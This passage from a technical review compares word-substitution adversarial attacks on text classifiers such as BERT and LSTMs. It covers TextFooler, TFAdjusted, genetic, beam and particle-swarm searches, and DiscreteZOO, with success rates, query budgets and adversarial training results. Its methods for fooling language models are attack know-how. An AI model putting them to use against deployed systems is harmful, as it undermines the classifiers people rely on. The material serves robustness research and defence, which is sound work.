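|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 814 | 186 |
| Altered sentences | 430 | 570 |

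They caught the alteration in 57% of their judgments of altered sentences, and they wrongly suspected an original in about 19%.

### TFAdjusted: the same search under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but has stricter rules. They chose the thresholds in two steps.

1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between words at 0.9, which allows an angle of about 26°.
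2. With that rule in place, they generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Workers rated 100 examples at each threshold, and on average they agreed that those generated at 0.98 preserved the meaning.

They also required every change to pass LanguageTool without adding errors.

The new sentence threshold is hard to compare with the old one. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder. The paper's appendix describes a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity, but in the notes released with their code, Morris and colleagues attribute the 0.98 threshold to the Universal Sentence Encoder. The two encoders can give quite different similarities for the same pair of sentences, so anyone reusing the threshold should check which one the code loads.

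In the phrase "some clever bits", TextFooler replaced "bits" with "smithereens", while TFAdjusted, which follows stricter rules, replaced it with "traits". Both changes switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Usually, though, TFAdjusted found no change that fooled BERT. Of ten sentences chosen at random from MR, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one.

The full results show the same pattern:

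| Dataset | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | Fall in points | Meaning rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 | – |

The ratings improved to roughly the target of 4, although Yelp's was still slightly below it. On MR, the workers' accuracy at telling real sentences from altered ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The attack no longer added grammatical errors by LanguageTool's count, because it rejected any change that did. LanguageTool is less reliable on MR, whose sentences are all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation.

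Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates don't quite prove this, because a threshold on vector similarity also rejects some good replacements. Some of TextFooler's original examples may well have kept their meaning even though the average rating was too low, and Morris and colleagues don't report how many examples scored 4 or more. The true share of sentences with a valid adversarial example could therefore be higher than TFAdjusted's success rate. They acknowledge that some attackers need fewer or looser constraints.

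### Two baselines for the same attack

The paper reports TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR as 86.6% in the comparison with TFAdjusted, but as 91.1% in the experiment that exchanges the search methods.

The lower figure probably comes from the original paper by Jin and colleagues, whose accuracies before and after the attack also give 86.6% on MR. The same calculation gives 85.0% for IMDB and 93.2% for Yelp, which match the TextFooler column above, but the results for SNLI and MNLI do not match. The higher figure must come from another run, in which TextFooler made an average of 77.0 queries per sentence instead of the original 166.

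The comparison of TextFooler with TFAdjusted on the three review datasets may therefore involve different BERT models before and after, which is the kind of problem Morris and colleagues set out to fix. Correcting it would not help TextFooler, since its fall on MR would be 80.5 points instead of 76.0 with 91.1% as the baseline.

### The word rule matters most

To see which of the new rules reduced TFAdjusted's success, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time:

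| Rules in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence-similarity rule | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word-similarity rule | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The 14.3% for MNLI differs slightly from the 14.8% in the main results.)

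Removing the word rule raised the success rate by 42 to 73 points, while removing the sentence rule raised it by 18 to 31 and removing the grammar checker by less than 2. On IMDB, the attack without a word rule succeeded more often than the original TextFooler (87.1% to 85.0%), even though it kept the strict sentence threshold and the grammar checker. This is plausible because that attack had no minimum word similarity, while TextFooler requires at least 0.5.

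These figures measure what each rule adds when the other two are already in place. The grammar checker has a small effect under TFAdjusted, probably because the similarity rules have already removed most of the ungrammatical replacements, such as "grates" for "grating". TextFooler itself added grammatical errors in 28% of its successful MR examples, so a checker could have rejected many of them.

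### Exchanging the searches

For the decisive experiment, Morris and colleagues combined each search with each set of rules. They ran all four combinations on 1,000 MR samples with a BERT victim. The success rates were:

| Rules | TextFooler's search | Genetic search | Effect of the genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 95.0% | +3.9 points |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 12.0% | +1.4 points |
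| Effect of the stricter rules | −80.5 points | −83.0 points | |

The success rate changed by 1.4 to 3.9 points when the search changed, and by 80.5 to 83.0 points when the rules changed. The genetic search succeeded more often under both sets of rules, without changing more of the text. Under TextFooler's rules, it replaced 17.2% of the words, compared with 18.9% for TextFooler's own search. Under the strict rules, both replaced about 11%, and their human ratings were nearly the same (4.06 for TextFooler's search and 4.11 for the genetic search).

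The earlier formula for splitting a gain into two parts shows why this undermines the original claim. Let s₁ be the genetic search, s₂ TextFooler's search, a₁ the genetic attack's rules and a₂ TextFooler's rules. On MR, the contribution of TextFooler's search is

r(s₂, a₂) − r(s₁, a₂) = 91.1 − 95.0 = −3.9 points

If the complete TextFooler attack beats the complete genetic attack on MR, its looser rules must therefore account for more than the whole gain.

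Morris and colleagues didn't report r(s₁, a₁), the genetic search under its own rules, so the contribution of the rules on MR is unknown. A rough estimate is possible from SST-2, where TextAttack's TextFooler recipe beat its genetic recipe by 48.3 points. If TextFooler's search also lowered its result by 3.9 points on SST-2, its rules added about 52 points.

The 80-point effect in the table comes from comparing TextFooler's rules with TFAdjusted's, which Morris and colleagues deliberately made strict. Milder rules would have produced a smaller effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much rules matter relative to search in general.

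The differences between the searches are also larger than they look. Under TextFooler's rules, its own search failed in only 8.9% of attacks, so a better search had little room to improve. The genetic search lowered the failure rate by 3.9 percentage points, which is a 44% reduction.

The result is more certain under TextFooler's loose rules than under TFAdjusted's strict ones. With 1,000 independent attacks in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.2 points under TextFooler's rules, where the lead is 3.9 points, and 2.8 points under TFAdjusted's, where the lead is only 1.4. If both searches attacked the same samples, comparing them sentence by sentence would be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. The genetic search also makes random choices, and the paper gives a single result for each combination.

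More importantly, the experiment compares only one pair of attacks on one dataset with one victim model. The original claim was about full IMDB reviews and SNLI pairs, with other victim models. The genetic search might do less well on long reviews, where its mutations have more words to cover. The experiment shows that TextFooler's higher success rate doesn't by itself demonstrate a better search, but it doesn't show that genetic search is better in general.

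### The price of the extra successes

TextFooler's search is far cheaper, which Jin and colleagues had also claimed as an advantage. The average numbers of queries per sentence were:

| Rules | TextFooler's search | Genetic search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0 | 3,225.7 | 42 |
| TFAdjusted | 27.1 | 4,431.6 | 164 |

Stricter rules shortened TextFooler's search but lengthened the genetic search, probably because the two fail differently. TextFooler's search goes through the ranked words once, so it finishes quickly if few of them have valid substitutes. The genetic search keeps breeding new texts for up to 20 rounds, and under the strict rules it fails 88% of the time.

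The exact counts may be inaccurate because Morris and colleagues tested their released recipes with version 0.2.10 of TextAttack, which predates the fix for query averages that were too low. The counts may also include requests that the cache answered, which would especially inflate the genetic search's total. Even if the cache had answered 90% of the genetic search's queries and none of TextFooler's, the genetic search would still have called the model about four times as often under TextFooler's rules.

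TextFooler's search is a better choice than the genetic search for an attacker limited to 100 queries per sentence. The genetic search mutates 60 copies of the sentence before its first round. Even with only two valid substitutes per word, that step alone would take 120 queries.

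## Which search method wins when the search space is fixed?

When all methods search the same space, beam search and particle swarm optimization usually have the highest success rates. Particle swarm makes about six times as many queries as beam search, but on short texts the extra queries add almost nothing to its success rate. These results come from *Searching for a Search Method*, in which Yoo and colleagues ran ten versions of the usual methods in three fixed search spaces. They also found that changing the search space affected the success rate far more than switching to a better search method did.

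### The benchmark

Morris and colleagues had compared only two search methods under the same rules, on one dataset. Yoo and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a new search method should test it in the search space of the method it is meant to beat. They fault the comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack, among others, for not meeting this standard. They also object that most papers ignored running time, which hid how much slower the population-based methods were.

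Their victim models were a BERT and an LSTM classifier for each of Yelp and MR, and a BERT classifier for SNLI. Testing these five models in three search spaces gave 15 scenarios. They attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR.

| Search space | Source of replacement words | Rules on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity and BERTScore |
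| WordNet | WordNet synonyms | Sentence-vector similarity |
| HowNet | Words that share HowNet's units of meaning | BERTScore |

In all three spaces, a search may replace a word only with one of the same part of speech, may not change stopwords, and may change each word only once. The same rules apply to the texts that crossover produces.

BERTScore uses BERT to match each piece of one text with the most similar piece of the other, then averages the similarities. Yoo and colleagues set every similarity threshold to 0.9, which is stricter for some measures than for others. It allows an angle of up to 26° between two word vectors and, on the angular scale, up to 18° between two sentence vectors. Because BERTScore averages over the whole text, one bad replacement in a 150-word review probably lowers the score very little.

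The HowNet space has no other check on meaning. Yoo and colleagues did not apply a word-similarity rule to HowNet or WordNet because some replacements might have no word vector and because they trusted these hand-made resources to supply words of similar meaning.

### What the ten methods achieved

The next table gives success rates against BERT in percent, with the average number of queries per successful attack in parentheses.

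| Search method | Yelp, embeddings | Yelp, WordNet | Yelp, HowNet | MR, embeddings | MR, WordNet | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 (61) | 53.9 (118) | 72.3 (279) | 17.6 (12) | 53.4 (24) | 48.8 (49) |
| Ranking, gradient | 33.2 (55) | 53.7 (94) | 77.6 (189) | 19.8 (14) | 53.4 (24) | 56.6 (46) |
| Ranking, unknown word | 33.2 (187) | 55.3 (232) | 92.3 (344) | 17.8 (28) | 55.6 (40) | 53.6 (58) |
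| Ranking, deletion | 33.7 (189) | 54.3 (238) | 91.9 (364) | 17.0 (29) | 54.0 (40) | 53.6 (59) |
| Ranking, PWWS | 35.3 (259) | 58.2 (395) | 95.1 (1,300) | 21.0 (41) | 58.2 (71) | 73.6 (205) |
| Greedy | 39.5 (810) | 63.2 (1,480) | 93.2 (3,668) | 20.6 (35) | 59.4 (69) | 78.6 (214) |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0 (2,857) | 65.9 (5,033) | 95.0 (10,766) | 21.4 (95) | 64.6 (170) | 80.6 (392) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7 (5,546) | 67.3 (9,674) | 95.6 (19,810) | 21.8 (175) | 65.8 (303) | 81.2 (632) |
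| Genetic | 37.6 (5,098) | 62.1 (8,257) | 89.3 (11,015) | 21.8 (516) | 65.6 (1,063) | 80.0 (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 (20,279) | 74.9 (28,971) | 96.6 (62,346) | 21.8 (2,413) | 65.4 (2,078) | 82.4 (2,039) |

Higher success rates soon require many more queries. On Yelp with embeddings, greedy search beat the unknown-word ranking by 6.3 points but made about four times as many queries. Beam search with width 8 added 3.2 points with seven times as many queries as greedy search, and particle swarm added another 4.5 points with nearly four times as many as beam search. On MR with embeddings, the three methods that used the most queries tied at 21.8%, while PWWS reached 21.0% with 41 queries.

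Particle swarm beat beam search with width 8 by an average of 1.2 points across all 15 scenarios. Nearly all of this lead came from Yelp, where it averaged 2.8 points, compared with about 0.1 on MR and SNLI.

Yoo and colleagues describe beam search with width 8 and particle swarm as the two most successful methods for every combination of victim model and dataset. Their results contain a few exceptions, such as SNLI with WordNet synonyms, where particle swarm came fourth. The margins in these cases are tiny, and on MR a difference of 0.2 points amounts to one sentence.

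They also doubt that PWWS is useful, since it usually succeeded less often than greedy search and made more queries in 8 of the 15 scenarios. All eight involve short texts. On Yelp, PWWS made only 27% to 46% as many queries as greedy search, and with HowNet it also fooled BERT more often, so it looks like a reasonable compromise for long texts.

### The search space matters more than the search

On MR, the same greedy search fooled BERT 20.6% of the time with embeddings, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. The next table compares the differences between search methods with the differences between search spaces. For each space, it gives the gap in percentage points between the most and least successful methods, excluding the random-order control and the gradient ranking, which needs white-box access. The last column gives the gap between greedy search's best and worst results across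 the three spaces.

| Victim and dataset | Between methods, embeddings | Between methods, WordNet | Between methods, HowNet | Between spaces, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 14.0 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 53.7 |
| BERT, MR | 4.8 | 11.8 | 28.8 | 58.0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 1.6 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 67.5 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 5.8 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 45.2 |
| LSTM, MR | 3.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 49.2 |

The largest gap between search methods (28.8 points) is well below the smallest gap between search spaces (45.2). In 11 of the 15 scenarios, the methods differed by less than 10 points.

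The gap between spaces depends on which spaces the researchers choose, and three spaces with similar rules would have produced a smaller gap. These three differ in both word source and constraints, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

On MR, the choice of search method matters most in the HowNet space, which is the largest. Greedy search made 214 queries per success there, compared with 35 in the embedding space. When there are few valid replacements, a simple search can try most of them, but when there are many, a poor early choice can make the attack fail. Yelp doesn't follow this pattern. Most methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in its HowNet space, so their success rates could not differ much. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that TextAttack's benchmark tasks are too easy and their constraints too strict for meaningful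 research on black-box attacks.

### Success on a query budget

Average query counts for successful attacks exclude the queries used in failed ones. Yoo and colleagues therefore also measured how many attacks each method completed within a fixed query limit, up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI.

On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods succeeded with few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the query budget grew. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind. Against BERT on Yelp, particle swarm's successful attacks averaged more than 20,000 queries in every search space, so even the largest budget stopped many attacks that would have succeeded with more queries.

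Text length explains much of this. A Yelp review has roughly seven or eight times as many words as an MR sentence. With embeddings, the number of queries was 6.7 times as high on Yelp as on MR for the unknown-word ranking, and 23 times as high for greedy search.

On SNLI, ranking the words didn't reduce the number of queries. With embeddings, greedy search made 7 queries per success, while search with the unknown-word ranking made 22, of which about 17 seem to have been used for ranking. The sentence that attacks usually change has only about eight words, so the software probably ranked the words of the other sentence too.

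Based on these results, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for inputs of one or two sentences and word importance ranking for inputs longer than a few sentences. If compute isn't limited, they recommend beam search or particle swarm for long inputs.

Later studies mostly agree about how many queries the methods need, although several involve decision-only attacks, where the attacker sees no scores. *TextHacker* (2022) uses BERT and IMDB to examine why the genetic and particle swarm methods do poorly when few queries are allowed. With a population of 30, each round used so many queries that the searches often reached the limit before they succeeded. The searches explored too little with a population of 4 and changed more of each text.

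In tests on MR and SST-2, *LimeAttack* (2023) found that widening the beam at first raised the success rate and reduced the share of changed words. Beyond a certain width, the extra queries lowered the success rate, and the paper uses a width of 10.

An improved beam search may not need a wide beam. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) reports that its modified search gained almost nothing from widths above 2. With a width of 1, it beat an ordinary beam search with a width of 6 on both SST-2 and Yelp.

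### Does the order of the words matter?

The unknown-word ranking beat a random order in every scenario, but by an average of only 4 points. Against BERT on MR with embeddings, the random order even beat ranking by deletion by three sentences, 17.6% to 17.0%.

This seems to conflict with the test by Jin and colleagues, in which a random order made TextFooler far less successful. But they held the share of changed words constant, so an attack that began with unimportant words could not make up for it by changing more words. In the benchmark, the search could continue until it ran out of words. Ranking therefore mainly reduces the number of changes an attack needs. On Yelp with embeddings, successful attacks changed 6.5% of words with the unknown-word ranking and 8.2% with a random order.

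The order in which a search changes words can still affect whether the attack succeeds. A whole-text constraint limits how much the text can differ from the original, so a search that changes unimportant words first may reach the limit before it gets to the important ones. This may be why the largest gap, 92.3% to 72.3%, occurred on Yelp with HowNet, where texts are long and BERTScore is the only check on meaning.

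A random order also uses no queries to measure importance. On the smallest query budgets, it and the gradient ranking did better than the unknown-word and deletion rankings, which spend their first queries on that step. Given enough queries, though, the unknown-word and deletion rankings matched or beat the gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 scenarios, so lacking access to gradients mainly slows an attacker down.

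### Which methods produce the best examples?

A method can succeed often and still produce poor examples. To compare quality, Yoo and colleagues used only inputs on which every method had succeeded. They measured the share of changed words, the sentence-vector similarity and the rise in perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model (here GPT-2) finds the text. For BERT on Yelp with embeddings, the results were:

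| Search method | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 8 | 3.2% | 0.950 | 20% |
| Greedy | 3.4% | 0.948 | 22% |
| PWWS | 4.4% | 0.942 | 27% |
| Genetic | 5.1% | 0.936 | 34% |
| Ranking, unknown word | 6.5% | 0.930 | 44% |
| Particle swarm | 6.6% | 0.929 | 47% |
| Random order | 8.2% | 0.920 | 59% |

Beam search changed the fewest words in every scenario, sometimes tying with greedy search. Both consider every word at each step and stop as soon as any change fools the model. Particle swarm had the highest success rate in this scenario, but its examples were slightly worse by all three measures than those of unknown-word ranking, which takes little computation. Beam search is probably the better choice for generating good examples for a robustness test, even on long texts.

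These are automatic measures, not human judgments. The selection also favours easy inputs, since even the weakest method had to succeed on them.

### Where this leaves the genetic algorithm

Yoo and colleagues call the genetic algorithm generally strictly worse than beam search. In the benchmark, it made more queries than beam search with width 8 in 11 of the 15 scenarios but had a higher success rate in only one, against the LSTM on MR with embeddings. There it succeeded 39.0% of the time to beam search's 38.6%, a difference of two sentences.

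That is compatible with the genetic search's earlier win over TextFooler's search, because TextFooler ranks words by deletion and Morris and colleagues didn't test beam search. The genetic algorithm also beat ranking by deletion in 14 of the benchmark's 15 scenarios. In the scenario closest to TFAdjusted's strict rules (BERT, MR and embeddings), it led by 4.8 points and made about 18 times as many queries. In the earlier experiment, it led by 1.4 points under strict rules, also with far more queries.

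Yoo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the genetic algorithm is often worse than simple greedy methods in both success rate and speed. Full greedy search had the higher success rate in only five scenarios, all on Yelp, while the genetic algorithm had the higher rate in all nine scenarios on MR and SNLI. The genetic algorithm may do worse on Yelp's long reviews because its number of mutations is fixed.

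### Why greedy search does so well

Greedy search never revises a choice, yet widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised the success rate by an average of only 2.1 points. Such a small gain would make sense if attacks on transformers were close to submodular, as Yoo and colleagues suspect. Lei, Wu and colleagues had worked out what submodularity would imply in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018).

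Let S be a set of word positions, and let f(S) be the highest score an attack can reach by replacing words only at those positions. The function f is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y and any position i outside Y,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

Allowing the attack to change one more position increases f by at least as much early on as it does later, when more positions are already allowed. Extra positions never lower f, because the attack can leave any word unchanged.

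Suppose the attack may change m words, and the best possible set of m positions would raise the current score by d. By diminishing returns, the separate gains from those m positions add up to at least d, so at least one of them must gain d/m or more. A greedy step takes the largest gain available, so it closes at least 1/m of the gap. After m steps, the remaining share of the original gap is at most

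(1 − 1/m)^m < 1/e ≈ 0.37

Greedy search is therefore certain to make at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement.

This is sometimes enough to guarantee success. If the original score is 0.10 and the best three changes would raise it to 0.80, the gap is 0.70. Greedy search leaves at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, of that gap, so it reaches at least 0.59, which is above the 0.5 needed to fool a two-label classifier. If the best possible score is only 0.60, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.45, so the attack may fail.

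Lei and colleagues proved submodularity, a form of diminishing returns, for two simplified classifiers. The first is a convolutional network without its final softmax layer, with windows of words that don't overlap and no negative output weights. For this network, the proof covers only replacements that push the filters in the attacker's favour. The second is a recurrent network whose running summary is a single number, again with restrictions on its weights. BERT is much more complicated than either, and Liu and colleagues found an example in a BERT model where diminishing returns don't hold.

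The guarantee doesn't quite describe ordinary greedy search either. Calculating f(S) means choosing the best combination of replacements at the positions in S, so a search that follows f would have to reconsider its earlier replacements whenever it adds a position, while ordinary greedy search keeps them. Word importance ranking fits the theory even less closely, because it doesn't compare the remaining words at each step.

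The benchmark supports submodularity only indirectly. Submodularity would limit how much a wider beam could help, and the gains were small. But on Yelp and MR, the wider beam added an average of 3.3 points against BERT and 1.1 against the LSTMs, so if small gains are a sign of submodularity, the LSTMs come closer to it.

Lei and colleagues also tested a search that changes several words at once. It uses gradients to choose five words, tries combinations of their replacements and keeps the best. They compared it with greedy search, which changes one word at a time. Both searches attacked a convolutional network, used the same replacement words and could change up to 20% of the text. The new search had a success rate of 45.4% on news articles and 55.9% on Yelp, compared with 28.4% and 45.0% for greedy search, and took about a quarter of the time or less.

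That is a large gain over a supposedly near-optimal method, but the victim was unusual because it randomly switched off 5% of its units even when making predictions, which made its scores noisy. Lei and colleagues think this noise made the small effect of a single replacement hard to detect, which put the one-word search at a disadvantage.

### Why cost matters: adversarial training

A robustness test may need a thousand adversarial examples. Adversarial training, which adds such examples to a model's training data, may need thousands for every epoch (pass through the data), because the model's weaknesses change as it learns. Based on the benchmark's averages, 6,000 successful attacks on Yelp reviews with embeddings would take about 1.1 million queries with the unknown-word ranking and 122 million with particle swarm.

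It is less clear whether the training works than how many resources it takes. When Morris and colleagues released TextAttack, they trained an LSTM on 3,000 SST-2 sentences and then on attacked versions that the software periodically regenerated. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, with no attack and under three attacks.

| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
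| Ordinary | 77.3 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 25.5 |
| On DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.4 | 35.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 |
| On DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.2 | 44.7 | 13.4 | 32.8 |
| On TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.9 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 39.4 |

Training on TextFooler examples protected the model against all three attacks but lowered its accuracy on unattacked text by more than 15 points. One possible reason is that the attacked sentences replaced the originals in the training data instead of being added to them. TextFooler's loose rules may also have produced some mislabeled training examples, since a changed sentence keeps its old label even if its meaning has reversed.

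The evidence conflicts on whether training on adversarial examples makes BERT more robust. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler examples to the training data and retrained the model, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues tried the same approach on MR with 7,382 examples from TextFooler and, separately, 825 from TFAdjusted. They trained five models on each dataset and found no significant change in robustness.

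Robustness varied a good deal between their five models, and even between epochs of the same model. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance. The strict attack also supplied fewer than one example for every eleven training sentences. In both studies, the examples came from attacks on a model that had already finished training, so they couldn't target weaknesses that appeared during retraining.

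In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) designed the A2T attack to make it practical to regenerate adversarial examples repeatedly during training. A2T takes replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, as TextFooler does, but ranks words by gradient, which saves a query for every word. It can use gradients because people who train a model have full access to it. A2T also checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that takes about a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder.

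TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Changing only its ranking method cut this to 8,760 seconds, and the complete A2T attack took 5,988. The 8,760-second run is the best measure of what the search contributes, because A2T also has stricter rules and succeeds less often. If the success rates that Yoo and Qi report elsewhere for ordinarily trained BERT (42.9% for A2T and 85.0% for TextFooler) apply here, A2T took about 14 seconds per successful example and TextFooler about 20, a much smaller difference than in the raw times.

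The training procedure begins with one ordinary epoch. Before each of the next three epochs, it generates adversarial examples against the current model until the number of successful ones equals 20% of the training set, then trains the model on these and the original examples. The next table gives the success rates of three attacks on BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
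|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The model became much harder to fool with the attack it had trained on. Protection against other attacks was substantial on IMDB but weak on MR and SNLI. On Yelp, TextFooler did slightly better than before. TextFooler's success rate on MR fell by only one point, close to the null result Morris and colleagues found on the same dataset. The choice of dataset may therefore explain part of the disagreement about adversarial training, though it can't explain the gain Jin and colleagues reported on MR.

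On IMDB, adding the same amount of data from an ordinary augmentation method, which made no attempt to fool the model, lowered A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 29.5%, so some of the improvement didn't require an attack. Adversarial examples amounting to 20% of the training set gave a more robust model than larger shares did. A2T training raised BERT's ordinary accuracy slightly on three of the four datasets and lowered it slightly on SNLI. A variant that took its replacement words from BERT predictions lowered accuracy on all four, perhaps because more of those replacements changed the correct label.

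Speed alone doesn't make an attack suitable for training. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared training on DeepWordBug's misspellings, which took 0.15 seconds per example, with training on TextFooler's synonyms, which took 0.7 seconds, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. On MR, DistilBERT's accuracy under a TextFooler attack rose from 5.5% to 9.3% after training on misspellings and to 17.7% after training on synonyms. On a dataset of offensive tweets, it rose from 11.6% to 19.2% with misspellings and to 43.2% with synonyms.

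Training on four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that, inside the model, the misspelled texts clustered in a few areas, while TextFooler's examples were more spread out. A2T saves time while still replacing words with synonyms. DeepWordBug takes little compute partly because it misspells words instead, and a model that learns to resist misspellings is still fairly easy to fool with synonyms.

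## Does search matter when few substitutions are allowed?

When few replacements are allowed, even a crude search finds a good share of the adversarial examples. Berger and colleagues found that, in the benchmark's embedding search space, an attack that tried one random replacement per word fooled BERT on 11.5% of MR sentences. Particle swarm fooled it on 22.0% but used about 450 times as many queries. The researchers conclude that simple heuristics suffice and that the benchmark is too constrained for useful research on search. Their results support the criticism of the benchmark better than the claim about heuristics.

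### An attack that estimates gradients

Berger and colleagues had set out to build a better search. An attacker who can't see a model's gradients can estimate them by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect on the output. For one pixel of an image, the estimate is

(f(x + μ) − f(x − μ)) / 2μ

where f is the model's output and μ a small change in brightness. This technique, zeroth-order optimization, had worked very well against image classifiers.

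A word can't change by a small amount, so their version, DiscreteZOO, measures the effect of jumping to neighbouring words in the counter-fitted embeddings. Let e be the vector of the current word and e_k the vector of the kth of n sampled neighbours. Let Δ_k be the change in score when that neighbour replaces the word. The estimated direction is

d = (1/n) × Σ [Δ_k / ‖e_k − e‖] × [(e_k − e) / ‖e_k − e‖]

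A neighbour shifts d toward itself if it raises the score and away from itself if it lowers the score. The attack moves from e in direction d and takes the real word nearest to the resulting point, unless that word lowers the score. (The paper's update formula subtracts the direction, but its pseudocode adds it, which is correct when the attack is meant to raise the score.) DiscreteZOO visits words in the order of the unknown-word ranking and stops early if a sampled neighbour already fools the model.

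On MR, the attack succeeded 20.4% of the time, just below greedy search. Three runs gave the same success rate to one decimal place, even though the attack samples at random. It could sample up to ten neighbours per word, but hardly any word had that many valid ones, so it was probably trying them all every time, and the gradient estimate contributed almost nothing.

### Four attacks with almost no search

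To find out how much a search contributes, Berger and colleagues built four simple baselines, all of which visit the words in random order:

- **Random** tries one randomly chosen replacement for each word and keeps it unless the score falls.
- **Farthest** tries only the valid replacement least similar to the current word.
- **Closest** tries only the most similar one.
- **Continued sampling** works like random but keeps going through the text until it fools the model or reaches a limit.

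Such heuristics choose each replacement without querying the victim model, but they then need a query to see whether it worked. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes them as working without queries.

The main experiments used two settings. The first applied the benchmark's thresholds of 0.9 for word similarity and BERTScore. The second had no constraints, so any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours could replace it. An appendix adds a middle setting with both thresholds at 0.7. The table gives percentage success rates against BERT on MR, with average queries in parentheses.

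| Method | Thresholds of 0.9 | Thresholds of 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 11.1 (5) | 27.0 (9) | 55.5 (13) |
| Random | 11.5 (5) | 33.6 (9) | 68.3 (12) |
| Farthest | 12.3 (5) | 36.1 (8) | 78.3 (11) |
| Continued sampling | 17.3 (15) | 63.9 (18) | 98.7 (16) |
| Ranking, random order | 16.8 (13) | 76.7 (55) | 99.6 (173) |
| Ranking, deletion | 17.0 (30) | 78.8 (68) | 99.8 (148) |
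| DiscreteZOO | 20.4 (33) | 60.5 (66) | 97.9 (119) |
| Greedy | 20.6 (35) | 84.6 (209) | 100 (1,112) |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8 (175) | 90.2 (933) | 100 (2,504) |
| Particle swarm | 22.0 (2,456) | – | 100 (4,010) |

### Why there is so little to search

The counter-fitted embeddings contain 65,713 words. At a similarity of 0.9 or more, the average word has 0.72 neighbours. Words that have any neighbours average 2.63, so only about 27% of the vocabulary has a replacement. The part-of-speech rule and BERTScore then remove some of these replacements. The averages weight every word equally, whereas common words count for more in running text, but the query counts suggest similar numbers there. If one query goes to the unchanged sentence, the random baseline tried about four replacements per sentence, one for each replaceable word. Ranked search in random order, which tries every substitute, tried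 about 2.6 times as many.

A sentence with five replaceable words and 2.63 substitutes for each has

3.63^5 − 1 ≈ 630

perturbations. Particle swarm averaged 2,456 queries, so on a sentence like this it would have been cheaper to try every perturbation.

### What the random baselines leave out

The random baseline and random-order ranking differ only in how many substitutes they try for each word, so the gap between them measures the benefit of choosing among substitutes. At thresholds of 0.9, the gap is 5.3 points. Greedy search, which also compares all the words at each step, adds another 3.8 points, and particle swarm adds 1.4 more. These gains are small in absolute terms, but together they nearly double the random baseline's success rate.

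The case that heuristics suffice therefore rests on continued sampling, which matched ranking by deletion (17.3% to 17.0%) with half the queries. But continued sampling may change the same word repeatedly, while the other methods may change each word only once. Its pseudocode draws new candidates from the neighbours of the current word, so the text can drift away from the original. Two steps of 26° each, the largest angle that a similarity of 0.9 allows, could add up to 52°, or a similarity of 0.62, unless the software also checks each word against the original. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger attack and present it as an upper limit for random sampling. A fair test would let every method change a word more than once.

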